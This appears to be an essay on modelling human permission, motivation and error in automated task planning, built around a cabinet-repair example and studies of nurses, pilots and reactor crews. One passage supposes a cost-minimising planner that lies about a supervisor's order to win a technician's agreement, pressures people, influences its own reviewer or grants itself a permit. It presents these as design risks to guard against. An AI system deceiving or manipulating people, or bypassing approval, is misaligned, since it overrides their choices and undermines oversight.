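Suppose the cabinet holds several units, and the software can detect that one has failed but not which. A fault light on each unit shows this, but only while the power is on. With the new conditions, swap_unit and the operators that support it look like this:

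| Operator | Executor | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask_technician | software | none | asked | none |
| agree | technician | asked | has agreed | asked |
| read_fault_light | technician | at cabinet, power on, unit faulty | knows which unit is faulty | none |
| swap_unit | technician | at cabinet, power off, spare in hand, unit faulty, **knows which unit is faulty, has agreed** | unit working | unit faulty, spare in hand, **knows which unit is faulty, has agreed** |

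The old four-step plan now fails at swap_unit. A valid plan takes seven steps:

1. ask_technician
2. agree
3. walk_to_cabinet
4. read_fault_light
5. cut_power
6. swap_unit
7. restore_power

The knowledge condition has changed the order of the steps as well as the length of the plan. The original plan cut the power before the technician set off. Doing so now would leave the fault light dark, and the plan would have to restore the power and cut it again. The shortest plans therefore send the technician to a live cabinet to read the light. That may be safe with the door closed, but the model does not include the door.

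Only swap_unit requires the technician's agreement, so a planner could have the technician walk to the cabinet, read the light and wait for the power to go off before the software asks whether they are willing to do the job. By then it is awkward to refuse. The technician also has to be willing to walk to the cabinet, so the modeller should add "has agreed" to the preconditions of walk_to_cabinet.

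The new delete effects of swap_unit remove "has agreed" and the technician's knowledge of which unit is faulty. Without these effects, the technician's agreement to one swap would cover every later swap, and the planner could schedule the next swap without having the technician check which unit is faulty.

The classical rule that anything not in the state is false is fairly safe here. If nobody has recorded that the technician knows which unit is faulty, the planner assumes they don't, and at worst adds an unnecessary check of the light. If nobody has recorded an agreement, the plan must include a step to get one.

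### Permission as a precondition

A technician's willingness to do a job is separate from their authority to do it. They may agree to a job they have no authority to do, or refuse one that a supervisor has authorised. The modeller can add "permit issued" as a precondition of swap_unit and define an operator issue_permit for the supervisor. If swap_unit is a durative action, the model should require the permit to remain valid throughout the swap, because it can expire or the supervisor can withdraw it.

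A missing permit is easier to overlook than a lack of strength, information or willingness. If the technician lacks any of those three, the unit stays faulty and somebody will probably notice. But the technician can replace the unit without a permit, and every goal fact will be true, so a test that runs the plan and checks only the final state would not reveal that the permit was missing.

The planner can also insert issue_permit into a plan as freely as cut_power, so a valid plan may depend on approval that the supervisor has not given. If the modeller defines the executor too broadly, the model may allow the software itself to issue the permit.

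A stricter approach omits the operator for issuing permits, so "permit issued" can only come from the initial state. The planner then finds no plan until a permit exists. The drawback is that the planner also cannot propose that someone apply for one.

### Motivation as a cost

The cabinet model treats willingness as all or nothing. In *Improved Task Planning through Failure Anticipation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues instead give each person scores from 0 to 10 for capacity, knowledge and motivation, where lower is better. Someone focused and committed to the task has a motivation score near 0, while someone distracted has a high one. Capacity depends on the location, because someone may be able to reach one shelf but not another. The planner adds the three scores to the cost of each action it gives that person, and replans whenever the scores change.

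Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a robot and a person who each had to help move two boxes. In one case the simulated person failed at every action. In the other, the person's contribution varied from run to run. These are the averages over 40 simulations:

| | Person always fails, without the numbers | Person always fails, with the numbers | Person varies, without the numbers | Person varies, with the numbers |
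|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 25% | 100% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Actions that failed | 44.5% | 8.5% | 36.8% | 11.0% |
| Share of actions assigned to the person | 65.6% | 31.9% | 63.1% | 41.2% |

Without the numbers, the planner kept giving the person the same action, and the person kept failing at it. With them, it gave more of the work to the robot, which never failed.

The improvement is large, but the simulation made it easier to achieve by basing the person's failures on the same numbers that the planner used. For example, an action with a motivation cost of 8 had a 20% chance of success. The results therefore show that a planner can make good use of accurate information about someone's motivation, but not that anyone can obtain it. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues left that to future work and suggested motion tracking, gaze tracking or commercial software for sensing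 emotions.

Unlike a precondition, a cost makes the planner less likely to choose someone but never rules them out. The robot could always take over in these tests, but if only the person can do the job, the planner will assign it to them however unwilling they are, because there is no other plan. Adding up the numbers can also mislead, since someone who is motivated and well informed but cannot reach the box at all has a total of 10, the same as someone with minor difficulties of 3, 3 and 4.

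Giving the robot most of the work also defeats the purpose of collaborating. *Planning Interactions as an Event Handling Solution*, a follow-up by Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, therefore adds actions that change the numbers. The robot can share knowledge, ask for help, give help or "motivate" the person. Motivating the person sets the motivation cost to 0. In a simulated case where the person gets distracted at the start, the old planner would have assigned all the work to the robot. The new one has the robot motivate the person, and the two then share the work as originally planned. Two more simulated cases cover a robot whose path is blocked and a person who does not know where to put a box. The paper reports no success rates.

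Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues describe the system as choosing between reassigning work and interacting. In their definitions, though, every work action has the precondition that no interaction is needed. Once the system decides that a distracted person needs motivating, neither the person nor the robot can do any more work until the robot has motivated them. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues acknowledge that the interaction always succeeds in their model, and that the model does not specify what the robot does to motivate the person.

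Brännström, Kampik and Nieves, in *Towards Human-Aware Epistemic Planning For Promoting Behavior-Change*, offer a more detailed account of what makes someone act. They use the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory on which a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, on what they think other people expect (the subjective norm), and on how much control they feel they have:

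intention = *w*₁ × attitude + *w*₂ × subjective norm + *w*₃ × perceived control

Each term is a sum of products. For attitude, each product is the person's expectation of an outcome times how good or bad they consider it. The weights can vary by activity, since other people's opinions, for instance, matter more in some than in others.

Brännström and colleagues' planner runs a virtual school cafeteria where children with autism can practise situations they find stressful. It can turn down the noise, dim the lights or add guides that show what to do next, but it cannot make a child join the queue. In one transition, the simulated child moves from the lobby to the queue only if none of three kinds of stress is high. If the only problem is that the child feels little control, the planner adds guides and the child moves on. The researchers report twelve such runs, all with a simulated child whose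 stress fell exactly as the rules specified, so the runs test whether the rules are consistent and not whether real children respond this way.

The paper also adds up the scores incorrectly in an example about a 13-year-old called John. His attitude, norm and control scores are −3, −4 and 6, which add up to −1, but the paper gives his intention as −9. That makes him look strongly opposed to entering the cafeteria, when with a total of −1 one small change might be enough to persuade him. The formal definitions restrict every score to between 0 and 1, so no product of scores can be negative, and expecting one more unpleasant outcome can never lower a person's intention.

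### Whether an action can make someone willing

In all these models, an action can make a person willing. One might object that asking someone to do something doesn't make them willing in the way that cutting the power changes the state of a circuit. A technician who is asked to work late considers the request and decides, and may decide differently tomorrow. An operator that lists "has agreed" as an effect treats this decision as an automatic result of the request.

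A planner needs only a good enough prediction of whether people will be willing to act, not a theory of the will. Planners already use rough predictions about parts such as bolts and batteries. If the technicians on shift almost always agree to replace a unit, a plan can reasonably assume that they will, just as it can assume that the spare will work.

This reply is convincing for scheduling, but less so when the planner can choose whom to ask and how, because the planner will then favour plans where the model predicts easy agreement, including those where the model is wrong. People's willingness can also change with how they are treated. A technician who always says yes may stop once the planner starts sending them every night job.

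The reply also does not make a prediction the same as an agreement. A planner may correctly predict that the technician would say yes even if nobody has asked. The cabinet model keeps the two separate if "agree" remains the technician's own action, which the planner can expect but not carry out, and if only the technician's actual answer adds "has agreed" to the state during execution. Cohen and Perrault's request operator fits this well because its effects stop at what the hearer understands. The problem is the automatic step from understanding to wanting.

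The moral position changes once the planner may choose actions because they alter someone's motivation. The planner then treats the technician's unwillingness as an unmet precondition to be satisfied at the lowest cost, rather than as a limit the plan must respect. Suppose three actions would each get the technician to agree: explaining that a hospital depends on the equipment (cost 3), offering overtime pay (cost 10), and falsely claiming that the supervisor has ordered the job (cost 1). A planner that minimises cost will choose the false claim.

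Cohen and Perrault's operator for informing would exclude that lie, because the speaker must believe the statement. But it would still let the planner mention the hospital and leave out that the job will run past the end of the shift. The operators also do not distinguish between giving someone a reason and pressuring them. If both have the effect "has agreed", they differ only in cost.

It can sometimes be acceptable for a planner to try to affect motivation. People encourage one another all the time, and the child in the virtual cafeteria has come to practise getting through it, so turning down the noise removes an obstacle to something the child is trying to do. The technician's case is different because the goal belongs to the organisation, and the technician might have good reasons not to share it. Whether the influence is justified depends on whose goal it serves and whether the person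 would still accept it if they knew how it worked, and a list of effects includes neither piece of information. The problem is more serious if the person being influenced is the reviewer who decides whether the plan may go ahead.

A cautious modeller could let the planner ask and give true information, but include no operator for overcoming a refusal. If the technician refused, the planner would have to find someone else or report that it had no plan. Some jobs would then take longer or not get done. But this restriction has a practical advantage as well as a moral one, because the technician may be refusing for a reason missing from the model, such as water on the floor by the cabinet. A planner that responds by setting the technician's motivation cost to 0 will send them to work there anyway.

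## How people's behaviour departs from the modelled step

A technician who knows which unit is faulty, has agreed to replace it and holds a permit may still not do what swap_unit describes. They may skip something, do it early, or do it in a way nobody foresaw. Some of these departures are slips, some are deliberate, and a few are better than the plan. Each makes a particular assumption in the model false, which gives a way to classify them:

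| Departure | Assumption that fails | Example from the cabinet job |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without a precondition | preconditions hold when the action starts | the technician pulls out the unit while the power is on |
| Omitting the step | the action takes place | the technician never reads the fault light |
| Changing the order | actions follow the planned sequence | the technician waits for the power to go off, then looks at the fault light, which is dark |
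| Producing a different effect | the listed effects follow | the spare is only halfway in, so the unit does not work |
| Confirming what was not done | a step reported as done is done | the technician reports the swap as finished while still tightening screws |
| Doing something unmodelled | only the listed facts change | the technician unplugs a neighbouring cable to make room |

One act can belong in two rows. Reading the fault light too late, for example, also means reading it without its precondition, "power on".

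Some preconditions are physically necessary. A technician who is still at the desk cannot pull out a unit, so a plan that is wrong about "at cabinet" stops. But a technician at the cabinet can pull out a unit while the power is on, or without a permit. An engineer can program a machine not to start in such cases, whereas for a person these preconditions are only instructions.

False confirmations are a particular problem for a planner because they put a false fact into its record of the state. In the cabinet plan, restore_power comes straight after swap_unit. If the software relies on the technician's report and the report comes a minute early, the power can come on while the technician's hands are in the cabinet.

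### Scans without checks in hospitals

False confirmation is well documented in hospitals. In those that use barcode systems, a nurse giving a drug scans the barcodes on the packet and the patient's wristband. A computer compares both with the drug order and warns of any mismatch. The scan is useful only because it is meant to show that this drug is about to go to this patient.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed computer logs, and found 15 types of workaround. Nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes instead of the wristbands, keeping the copies on doorframes, carts, scanners or belt rings. Some scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet, so the check would miss a packet containing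 a different strength. Others recorded a drug as taken before the patient had swallowed it.

The logs covered one month at four of the hospitals. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations and 4.2% of about 142,000 patient checks. Koppel and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure how common workarounds are. An override shows up in the log because the nurse has to give a reason, but scanning a copied barcode on a doorframe produces a normal match, so the log looks the same as if the nurse had checked the patient.

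Most of the 31 causes were mundane. Patients chewed their wristbands, batteries died, and some carts were too big for the room. On some packets, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. A modeller writing an operator for "scan the patient" would probably list "nurse at bedside" as a precondition but leave out "wristband not chewed", which is another example of the qualification problem. When an unlisted condition fails, the plan contains no alternative, so the nurse has to improvise one while the patient waits for the drug.

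The systems were still useful. Over a year, almost 24,000 alerts at the four hospitals apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the warning. But Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a newer observational study that found the problems still widespread. It also describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse bypassed the check by copying the label from the ordering system.

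### Checklists in the cockpit

Airline pilots also deviate from their procedures, which are some of the most carefully written anywhere. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, report what Berman, an airline pilot, saw from the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He noted every deviation he could, however small, and counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38.

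In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said that it was correctly set when it was not. One captain, for instance, answered "On" for an air supply that was off. The crews corrected only 18% of all departures, and the rate varied enormously by type:

| Departure | Times seen | Times corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or late callout | 211 | 12 |
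| Omitted cross-check | 113 | 1 |
| Wrongly configured system | 62 | 32 |
| Skipped a sequence of actions and went straight to the checklist meant to verify it | 48 | 1 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Failed to call for a checklist | 13 | 10 |

People caught the departures that had noticeable results. A controller who gets no answer will ask again, but an omitted cross-check has no visible effect. Captains pointed out 27.9% of the departures that first officers made while flying, whereas first officers pointed out 12.1% of those that captains made. The observations do not show whether first officers noticed less or were more reluctant to speak up.

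Each flight offers a huge number of opportunities for departures. One airline, for example, had 197 checklist challenges and responses, and pilots could get each wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that fifteen departures per flight is a rate of well under 1% per opportunity. In the 31 flights whose outcomes they examined in detail, 89% of departures had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard, while 8.5% put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or configuration. A single observer made all these judgements, and he could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not what the pilot was looking at.

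Omissions can also be fatal. Between 1987 and 2001, the United States had 27 major airline accidents attributed mainly to crew error. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that in five of them the crew forgot a flight-critical task and the checklist did not catch it. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found memory failures in about 6% of 1,299 aviation incident reports and attributed them to how memory normally works during routine, well-learned tasks. One of their four categories is habit capture, in which a familiar routine takes over when the situation calls for something else.

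### Estimating error rates

Safety engineers have been trying to predict such failures for decades, especially in nuclear power. In human reliability analysis (HRA), an analyst takes an accident scenario, identifies the points at which the operators could fail, and estimates a probability for each. Many methods adjust for performance-shaping factors, such as stress, training, available time and the quality of the procedure. SPAR-H, a method developed for US nuclear regulation, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. High stress doubles this, and a highly complex situation multiplies it by five. For a diagnosis under both conditions, the estimate is

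0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.10

Analysts also allow for dependence, usually by assuming that someone who has failed at one action is more likely to fail at the next. THERP, an older method, has a formula for each degree of dependence. For high dependence, an error probability *p* becomes (1 + *p*)/2 after an earlier failure, so 1% rises to 50.5%.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014) describes a test of how well such predictions match what people do. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted the results using various HRA methods. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

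Each type of accident had an easier and a harder version. In one type, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the generator and isolate it. In the easier version, 1 of 14 crews missed the time limit. In the harder version, a steam line also broke and the usual radiation readings were missing, and 7 of 14 crews missed the limit. All the crews eventually identified and isolated the generator.

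Even without the highest and lowest estimates, the predictions for any one action differed by up to a factor of 100 in the burst-tube scenarios and by a factor of ten or slightly more in scenarios where the reactor lost its feedwater. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic. Many underestimated the difficulty of the hardest actions, partly because analysts assumed that detailed emergency procedures would lead all crews to act in much the same way. But crews moved through the procedures at different speeds and in different ways, and had to make judgements that the procedures did not cover.

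The analysts were too pessimistic about whether crews would recover from an earlier failure. In the harder feedwater scenario, seven of ten crews missed the study's deadline for starting emergency cooling. Most analyst teams had used a THERP-style dependence rule and predicted that crews missing the deadline would probably fail again, but all seven started the cooling before the reactor core was damaged. The NRC study suggests that analysts should weigh the effect of an earlier failure against new information. In this scenario, the faulty gauges became easier to recognise with time because the water levels they showed had stopped changing.

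For easy actions, the trials could not distinguish good predictions from bad ones. When none of ten crews fails, the study's statistical method gives a 90% range for the true error rate of about 0.02% to 17%, so predictions of 0.1% and 10% both fit. The crews were also smaller than usual and worked with unfamiliar screen-based controls. Given how far expert estimates differed, the error rate implied by a planner's 99% success figure for a manual step could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, unless the figure comes from many observations of that step.

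### The reliability of twenty steps

Suppose, though, that the figure is right, and that a plan has twenty manual steps which people each perform correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all twenty go right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Almost one run in five therefore contains an error. For the whole plan to be 99% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable, which allows one error in 2,000 attempts.

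Errors are often not independent but cluster in particular people and on particular days. On the flights Berman observed, crews who deviated more from procedure before take-off also tended to deviate more afterwards (the correlation was 0.54). Pairs of pilots on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other pairs.

Suppose a technician's errors cluster, with 0.5% of steps wrong on nine days out of ten and 5.5% on the tenth. The average is still 1%. The chance of completing all twenty steps correctly is about 90% on a normal day and 32% on a bad one, or 85% overall. Clustering slightly improves the overall figure because more of the errors fall in the same runs. The figure would be 99% if every run went either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 80% if no run contained more than one error.

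Dependence does more harm when one step is supposed to catch an error in another. If a technician makes an error 1% of the time and a colleague's check independently misses 10% of errors, one error gets through per 1,000 attempts. If the check instead has what THERP calls high dependence on the technician's work, perhaps because both people have the same wrong idea of which unit is faulty, it misses (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%, of the errors, and 5.5 get through per 1,000 attempts.

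In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 crashed, killing all 121 people on board. Someone, apparently in maintenance, had left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots missed it during their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. Three independent checks would rarely all miss the same switch, but these pilots had presumably found it correctly set on almost every previous flight and expected it to be correct again. Dismukes and Berman suggest that such expectations can make a pilot look directly at a wrongly set control and see it as correct, though they call their psychological explanations somewhat speculative.

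Automation can also remove a check's independence. As an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, the pilot who is not flying should call out "one thousand to go" shortly before an automatic chime sounds. Pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often because they waited for the chime. If someone has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound at the right moment, and a pilot who waits for it will not make the call then either.

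Catching errors helps, but the catch rate has to be high to make much difference. If people correct 18% of errors, the twenty-step plan's chance of success rises from 82% to 85%. At 63%, a rate that Dismukes and Berman quote from a flight simulator study, it reaches 93%. An average catch rate is a poor guide to any particular step. A technician who has forgotten to bring the spare will notice at the cabinet, but one who has skipped a voltage test may never notice, or may notice only after getting a shock.

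### Generating errors from a task model

An engineer cannot tell from error rates which errors would be dangerous. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) presents a method in which a program looks for dangerous errors by introducing errors into a model of the correct procedure and following the consequences.

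The method starts with a task model much like a hierarchical planner's. Each task or subtask can have a precondition and conditions for when it repeats and when it is complete. Other rules determine, for example, whether the person must do a task's parts in a fixed order or do exactly one of them.

The program then adds errors. At each point the simulated person can do the right action, omit it, jump to another part of the task, repeat an earlier action, or insert one that does not belong. The analyst sets the maximum number of errors. Without a limit the results would often be useless because, as Bolton and colleagues point out, a pilot can always crash the aircraft.

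Next, the program combines the task model with a model of the machine and gives the result to a model checker, software that searches every state the combined system can reach for a violation of a stated safety rule. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led there. Otherwise, it has proved that no combination of errors up to the limit can break the rule in that model.

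For the cabinet, the rule might be that the power is never on while the technician is working inside. Suppose that in the model, the software restores the power after the technician reports the job as finished. With a limit of one error, the checker would quickly find a dangerous sequence in which the technician reports too early. The engineer could add a switch that keeps the power off while the cabinet door is open, then run the search again. Bolton and colleagues followed the same procedure with a model of a radiation therapy machine, found a problem that a human error could cause, and changed the design to prevent it.

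The search grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. A task of twenty steps has 211 variants in which the person omits at most two steps, and 21,700 in which they omit at most five. Jumps, repetitions and insertions add many more.

The method generates errors by their outward form, regardless of why someone would make them. Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, instead start from the conditions that govern the task and generate errors in which the person misapplies them. In the cabinet example, a technician might treat "power off" as true when it is not and start the swap.

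When researchers tried the two approaches on a radiation therapy machine and a pain medication pump, each missed the failures that the other found. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser therefore combined them in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, defining errors by where behaviour diverges from the task. The combined method found both sets of failures. It also found both known and new failures when applied to the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter.

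A model checker shows that a sequence is possible but not how likely it is, so it complements HRA. It is also limited to what the model includes. It can check sequences in which the technician skips or repeats any modelled action, but not ones in which they unplug a neighbouring cable that nobody has modelled. It would probably not have found the barcodes on belt rings either, unless an analyst had allowed for a barcode being somewhere other than on a patient.

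### When the procedure is wrong

A person who departs from the modelled step is not necessarily wrong. The feedwater scenario at Halden shows how following a procedure exactly can go wrong. When a reactor's steam generators lose their water supply, the crew can cool the reactor by releasing hot coolant and pumping in fresh water. The written procedure told crews to start when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%, or when the reactor coolant reached a certain high pressure. But the scenario's designers had made two of the three level gauges faulty, so the water-level condition could never appear to be met.

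Three crews out of ten started cooling before the generators were empty. In one, an operator realised that the readings made no sense, concluded that the real levels were below 12%, and persuaded the supervisor to depart from the literal instruction in order to serve its purpose. The other two crews met the procedure's pressure condition for starting more or less by accident. The pressure rose because one crew had turned on a safety system that was not needed and the other had trouble reducing the pressure.

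A success count would treat all three crews alike, although only one had recognised the problem. Good outcomes can also hide bad departures. On eight of Berman's flights, the crew continued to land when the rules required them to abandon the approach because the aircraft was not properly stabilised. All eight aircraft stabilised before touchdown, one only at 200 feet. The rule exists for the occasions when an aircraft does not stabilise in time, so these landings don't show that it was too strict.

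Other departures are reasonable responses to competing demands. A pilot may miss a callout because air traffic control is speaking, and listening to the controller is the right priority. A nurse may skip the scan in an emergency, or to avoid waking a patient who is receiving a drug through a drip. Koppel and colleagues conclude that workarounds can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and may not decrease when the rules are enforced more strictly.

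When many people depart from a procedure in the same way, the procedure itself may be at fault. At one airline, most crews handled one descent checklist differently from the written method, and Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that the method might not suit real flights. Another checklist required crews to stop halfway and return later, which made it easy to forget the rest. The airline rewrote that checklist during the study. A modeller can likewise treat common departures as evidence of missing preconditions. If technicians keep unplugging the neighbouring cable, swap_unit probably needs the precondition that the unit is accessible.

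### Do plans cause actions?

In all these cases there is a correct step, and people either follow it or do not. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman questioned this picture in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which grew out of research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Suchman was responding to a common view in artificial intelligence and cognitive science that purposeful action consists of forming a plan and executing it. On Suchman's account, plans are resources that people use when they act, not what causes or controls their actions. The argument goes roughly like this:

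1. Every action takes place in particular circumstances, which nobody can fully foresee.
2. Plans and instructions are general, so they do not settle exactly what to do in those circumstances. "Pull out the unit" does not specify how hard to pull or what to do about a cable in the way.
3. More detail does not solve this, because someone has to interpret the additional instructions as well.
4. The person therefore has to work out on the spot what following the plan amounts to.
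5. So the plan does not determine the action. It helps people prepare for a situation beforehand and explain what they did afterwards.

Suchman's best-known example is someone about to canoe through rapids. The canoeist may study the water from above and plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then move right. In the rapids, success depends on how skilfully the canoeist responds to the current. The plan is still useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

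Suchman also filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and estimated the users' place in it from the few things it could detect, such as a button press or an opened cover. When the users misunderstood an instruction but happened to trigger the expected signal, the system continued as if they had followed it correctly. When it displayed the same instruction again, the users could not tell whether to make the next copy or whether they had made a mistake.

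The first four premises are hard to deny, but the fifth does not follow from them if "determine" means "cause", because a cause need not settle every detail of its effect. If a technician walks to a cabinet at three in the morning because that is a step in the plan, the plan is surely part of the reason they are there, even though it does not specify where to put their feet. The argument does establish that a plan cannot be the whole explanation of what someone does.

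Psychological research gives some support to this more moderate conclusion. *Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies of how people plan. People tend to solve neat, abstract puzzles from the top down and in order. With messy real problems, they make a rough plan around a few key steps, then revise it as the situation changes. They still make and use plans in these cases, but they don't execute a fixed sequence.

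Philip Agre and David Chapman, then computer scientists at MIT, reached a similar view by building programs. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It never made a plan. It kept track of things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the block I'm pushing", and chose each move based on the current situation. In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), they distinguished two ideas of a plan. A plan can be like a computer program, which the executor runs mechanically, or like directions from a friend, which the executor has to interpret by looking around. They argued that the first idea requires far too much detail and copes badly with unpredictable events, and that human plans are more like directions.

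Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon defended the traditional approach in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They argued that planning programs had never been limited to following a fixed script, because a program can observe the results of its actions and revise its plan. They also claimed that Pengi supported their side, because a program that registers "the block I'm pushing" and acts on it is using an internal symbol for something in the world, and the traditional theory says that thinking consists of using such symbols. Agre answered that Vera and Simon were defending a worldview broad enough to redescribe almost any system in its own terms, not a claim that evidence could test.

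Vera and Simon are right that an agent can have a plan and act flexibly. But this does not answer Suchman's point about interpretation, because a program can revise its plan only in response to things its designers enabled it to recognise. The photocopier's help system, for example, could have replanned after every button press and still misunderstood its users.

For someone writing operators, much of the disagreement matters less than it seems, because an operator such as swap_unit specifies only preconditions and effects and leaves the technician to work out the rest, as Suchman says people always do. The difficulty is in determining whether the job went as expected, because the planner may have no more information than the photocopier did.

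## Planning for steps the planner does not control

The cabinet plans so far are joint plans, which put the person's actions and the machine's in a single sequence. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) defines a joint plan as a sequence of actions, drawn from the planner's own model and its estimate of the person's model, that achieves both the planner's goals and the person's. Finding one is ordinary planning with more operators. But the planner then treats the technician like the power switch, assuming that they will do the swap when the plan calls for it and that the swap will work.

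A joint plan can include actions for a person without telling them what to do, though. In *HINT-Plan* (2026), a household robot infers a person's goal, then plans for both of them. The person's half is only a "surrogate plan", one feasible way to reach the inferred goal, which the robot uses to avoid conflicts such as both needing the same item. The robot still prepares for one course of events, so its own half may no longer fit if the person does something else. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a survey, describes many methods for planning with several agents as unsuitable for work with people because people are so unpredictable.

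An action is uncontrollable if the planner can predict, but not set, its outcome, its timing or whether someone chooses to do it. Planners use different methods to allow for each.

### Steps with several outcomes

A nondeterministic action has one list of preconditions but several possible sets of effects. The planner knows what could happen, but not which outcome will occur. For example, swap_unit might have two outcomes:

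- The spare fits. The unit is working, and the other effects of swap_unit follow as before.
- The spare does not fit. The technician puts the old unit back, and no facts change.

The right next step depends on the outcome of the swap, so the planner produces a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions. A policy specifies an action for each state that may arise. Here, the action is to try the swap again if the unit is still faulty, and to restore the power if the unit is working.

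*Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (2003) distinguishes three kinds of solution:

| Solution | What it guarantees | Does the cabinet job have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the goal is reached if the outcomes are favourable | yes |
| Strong | the goal is reached whatever the outcomes | no |
| Strong cyclic | the goal always remains reachable, by trial and error if necessary | yes |

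A planner can look for a strong solution by working backwards from the goal. In the version that Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026) describe in *FONDANT*, *T*₀ is the set of states in which the goal holds. Each round then adds the states from which some action is certain to lead into the set:

*T*ᵢ₊₁ = *T*ᵢ ∪ {*s* : some action possible in *s* has all its outcomes in *T*ᵢ}

In the cabinet job, the state after a successful swap joins the set in the first round, because restore_power leads straight to the goal. The state before the swap never joins, because one outcome of swap_unit leads back to that same state, which would already have to be in the set. The job therefore has no strong solution, and a planner that required one would report failure. Strong planning is also harder than classical planning. Aminof and colleagues note that it is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed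 grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The strong cyclic solution is to keep trying, which is certain to succeed only under an assumption called fairness. Fairness means that if an action occurs infinitely many times in the same state, each of its possible effects also occurs infinitely often (*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, 2026). Under this assumption, a swap that can succeed will eventually succeed if it is retried.

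Fairness, the assumption that an action will eventually succeed if it is retried often enough, is doubtful when failures have a lasting cause. Suppose one in ten attempts to swap in a spare part fails. If the failures are independent, three in a row happen in one job in 1,000. But if one cabinet in ten has a bent pin that stops any spare from fitting, three in a row happen in one job in ten, and every later attempt on those jobs will fail too. The same is true of a technician who has misunderstood how the latch works. The model treats the attempts as independent because it has no fact for the pin or the misunderstanding.

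Even where fairness holds, it sets no limit on the number of attempts. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) proves that if every action has a positive cost, a policy that can loop has no maximum cost. Its example is a shopping program that wants to undo an order and get the item back into its cart. If the item has shipped, this costs at least 12 (10 to return it, 1 to search and 1 to add it to the cart). There is no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the program tries to add it. In the cabinet, the power is off during every retry, so a plan that eventually succeeds could still cause a very long outage.

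Aminof and colleagues' planner can also produce a best-effort policy, which follows a strong policy wherever one exists and a weak one otherwise. For the cabinet, it would retry the swap as the strong cyclic policy does, but would not guarantee that the job gets finished. This seems a more accurate description of a plan that depends on a person getting something right.

Some guarantees do not need fairness. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States*, the planner receives a set of fail states and searches for a policy that can never enter one. An engineer could declare "power on while the technician is working inside" a fail state. The policy would then have to avoid it after every possible outcome, even if the unit never gets replaced. The cabinet model would first need a fact for whether the technician is inside.

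### Plans that survive a limited number of faults

A compromise is to plan for at most *k* faults, where a fault is any outcome other than the normal one. With *k* = 0 this is classical planning. As *k* grows, the requirement approaches that of a strong solution. The planner can find such plans by adding a fault counter to the state and looking for a strong solution to the modified problem. Once the counter reaches *k*, the modified problem allows only normal outcomes.

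The cabinet job now has a solution with a maximum length. If *k* = 2 and each attempt takes ten minutes, the technician makes at most three attempts and the work lasts at most 30 minutes.

Suppose, however, that a failed attempt ruins the spare. The technician then needs three spares to succeed despite two faults. If they carry only one at a time and the store is a five-minute walk away, two round trips raise the maximum time from 30 minutes to 50. If the store has only one spare, no plan can succeed after even one fault. Planning for faults would reveal this before anyone cut the power, which is a practical advantage over planning only for success.

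Allowing for one or two faults makes a plan much less likely to fail. The table is for the earlier plan with twenty manual steps and an average error rate of 1% per step. In the last column, errors cluster on one bad day in ten, as before. The figures exclude further errors during repairs.

| Faults the plan can survive | Chance of success, independent errors | Chance of success, clustered errors |
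|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

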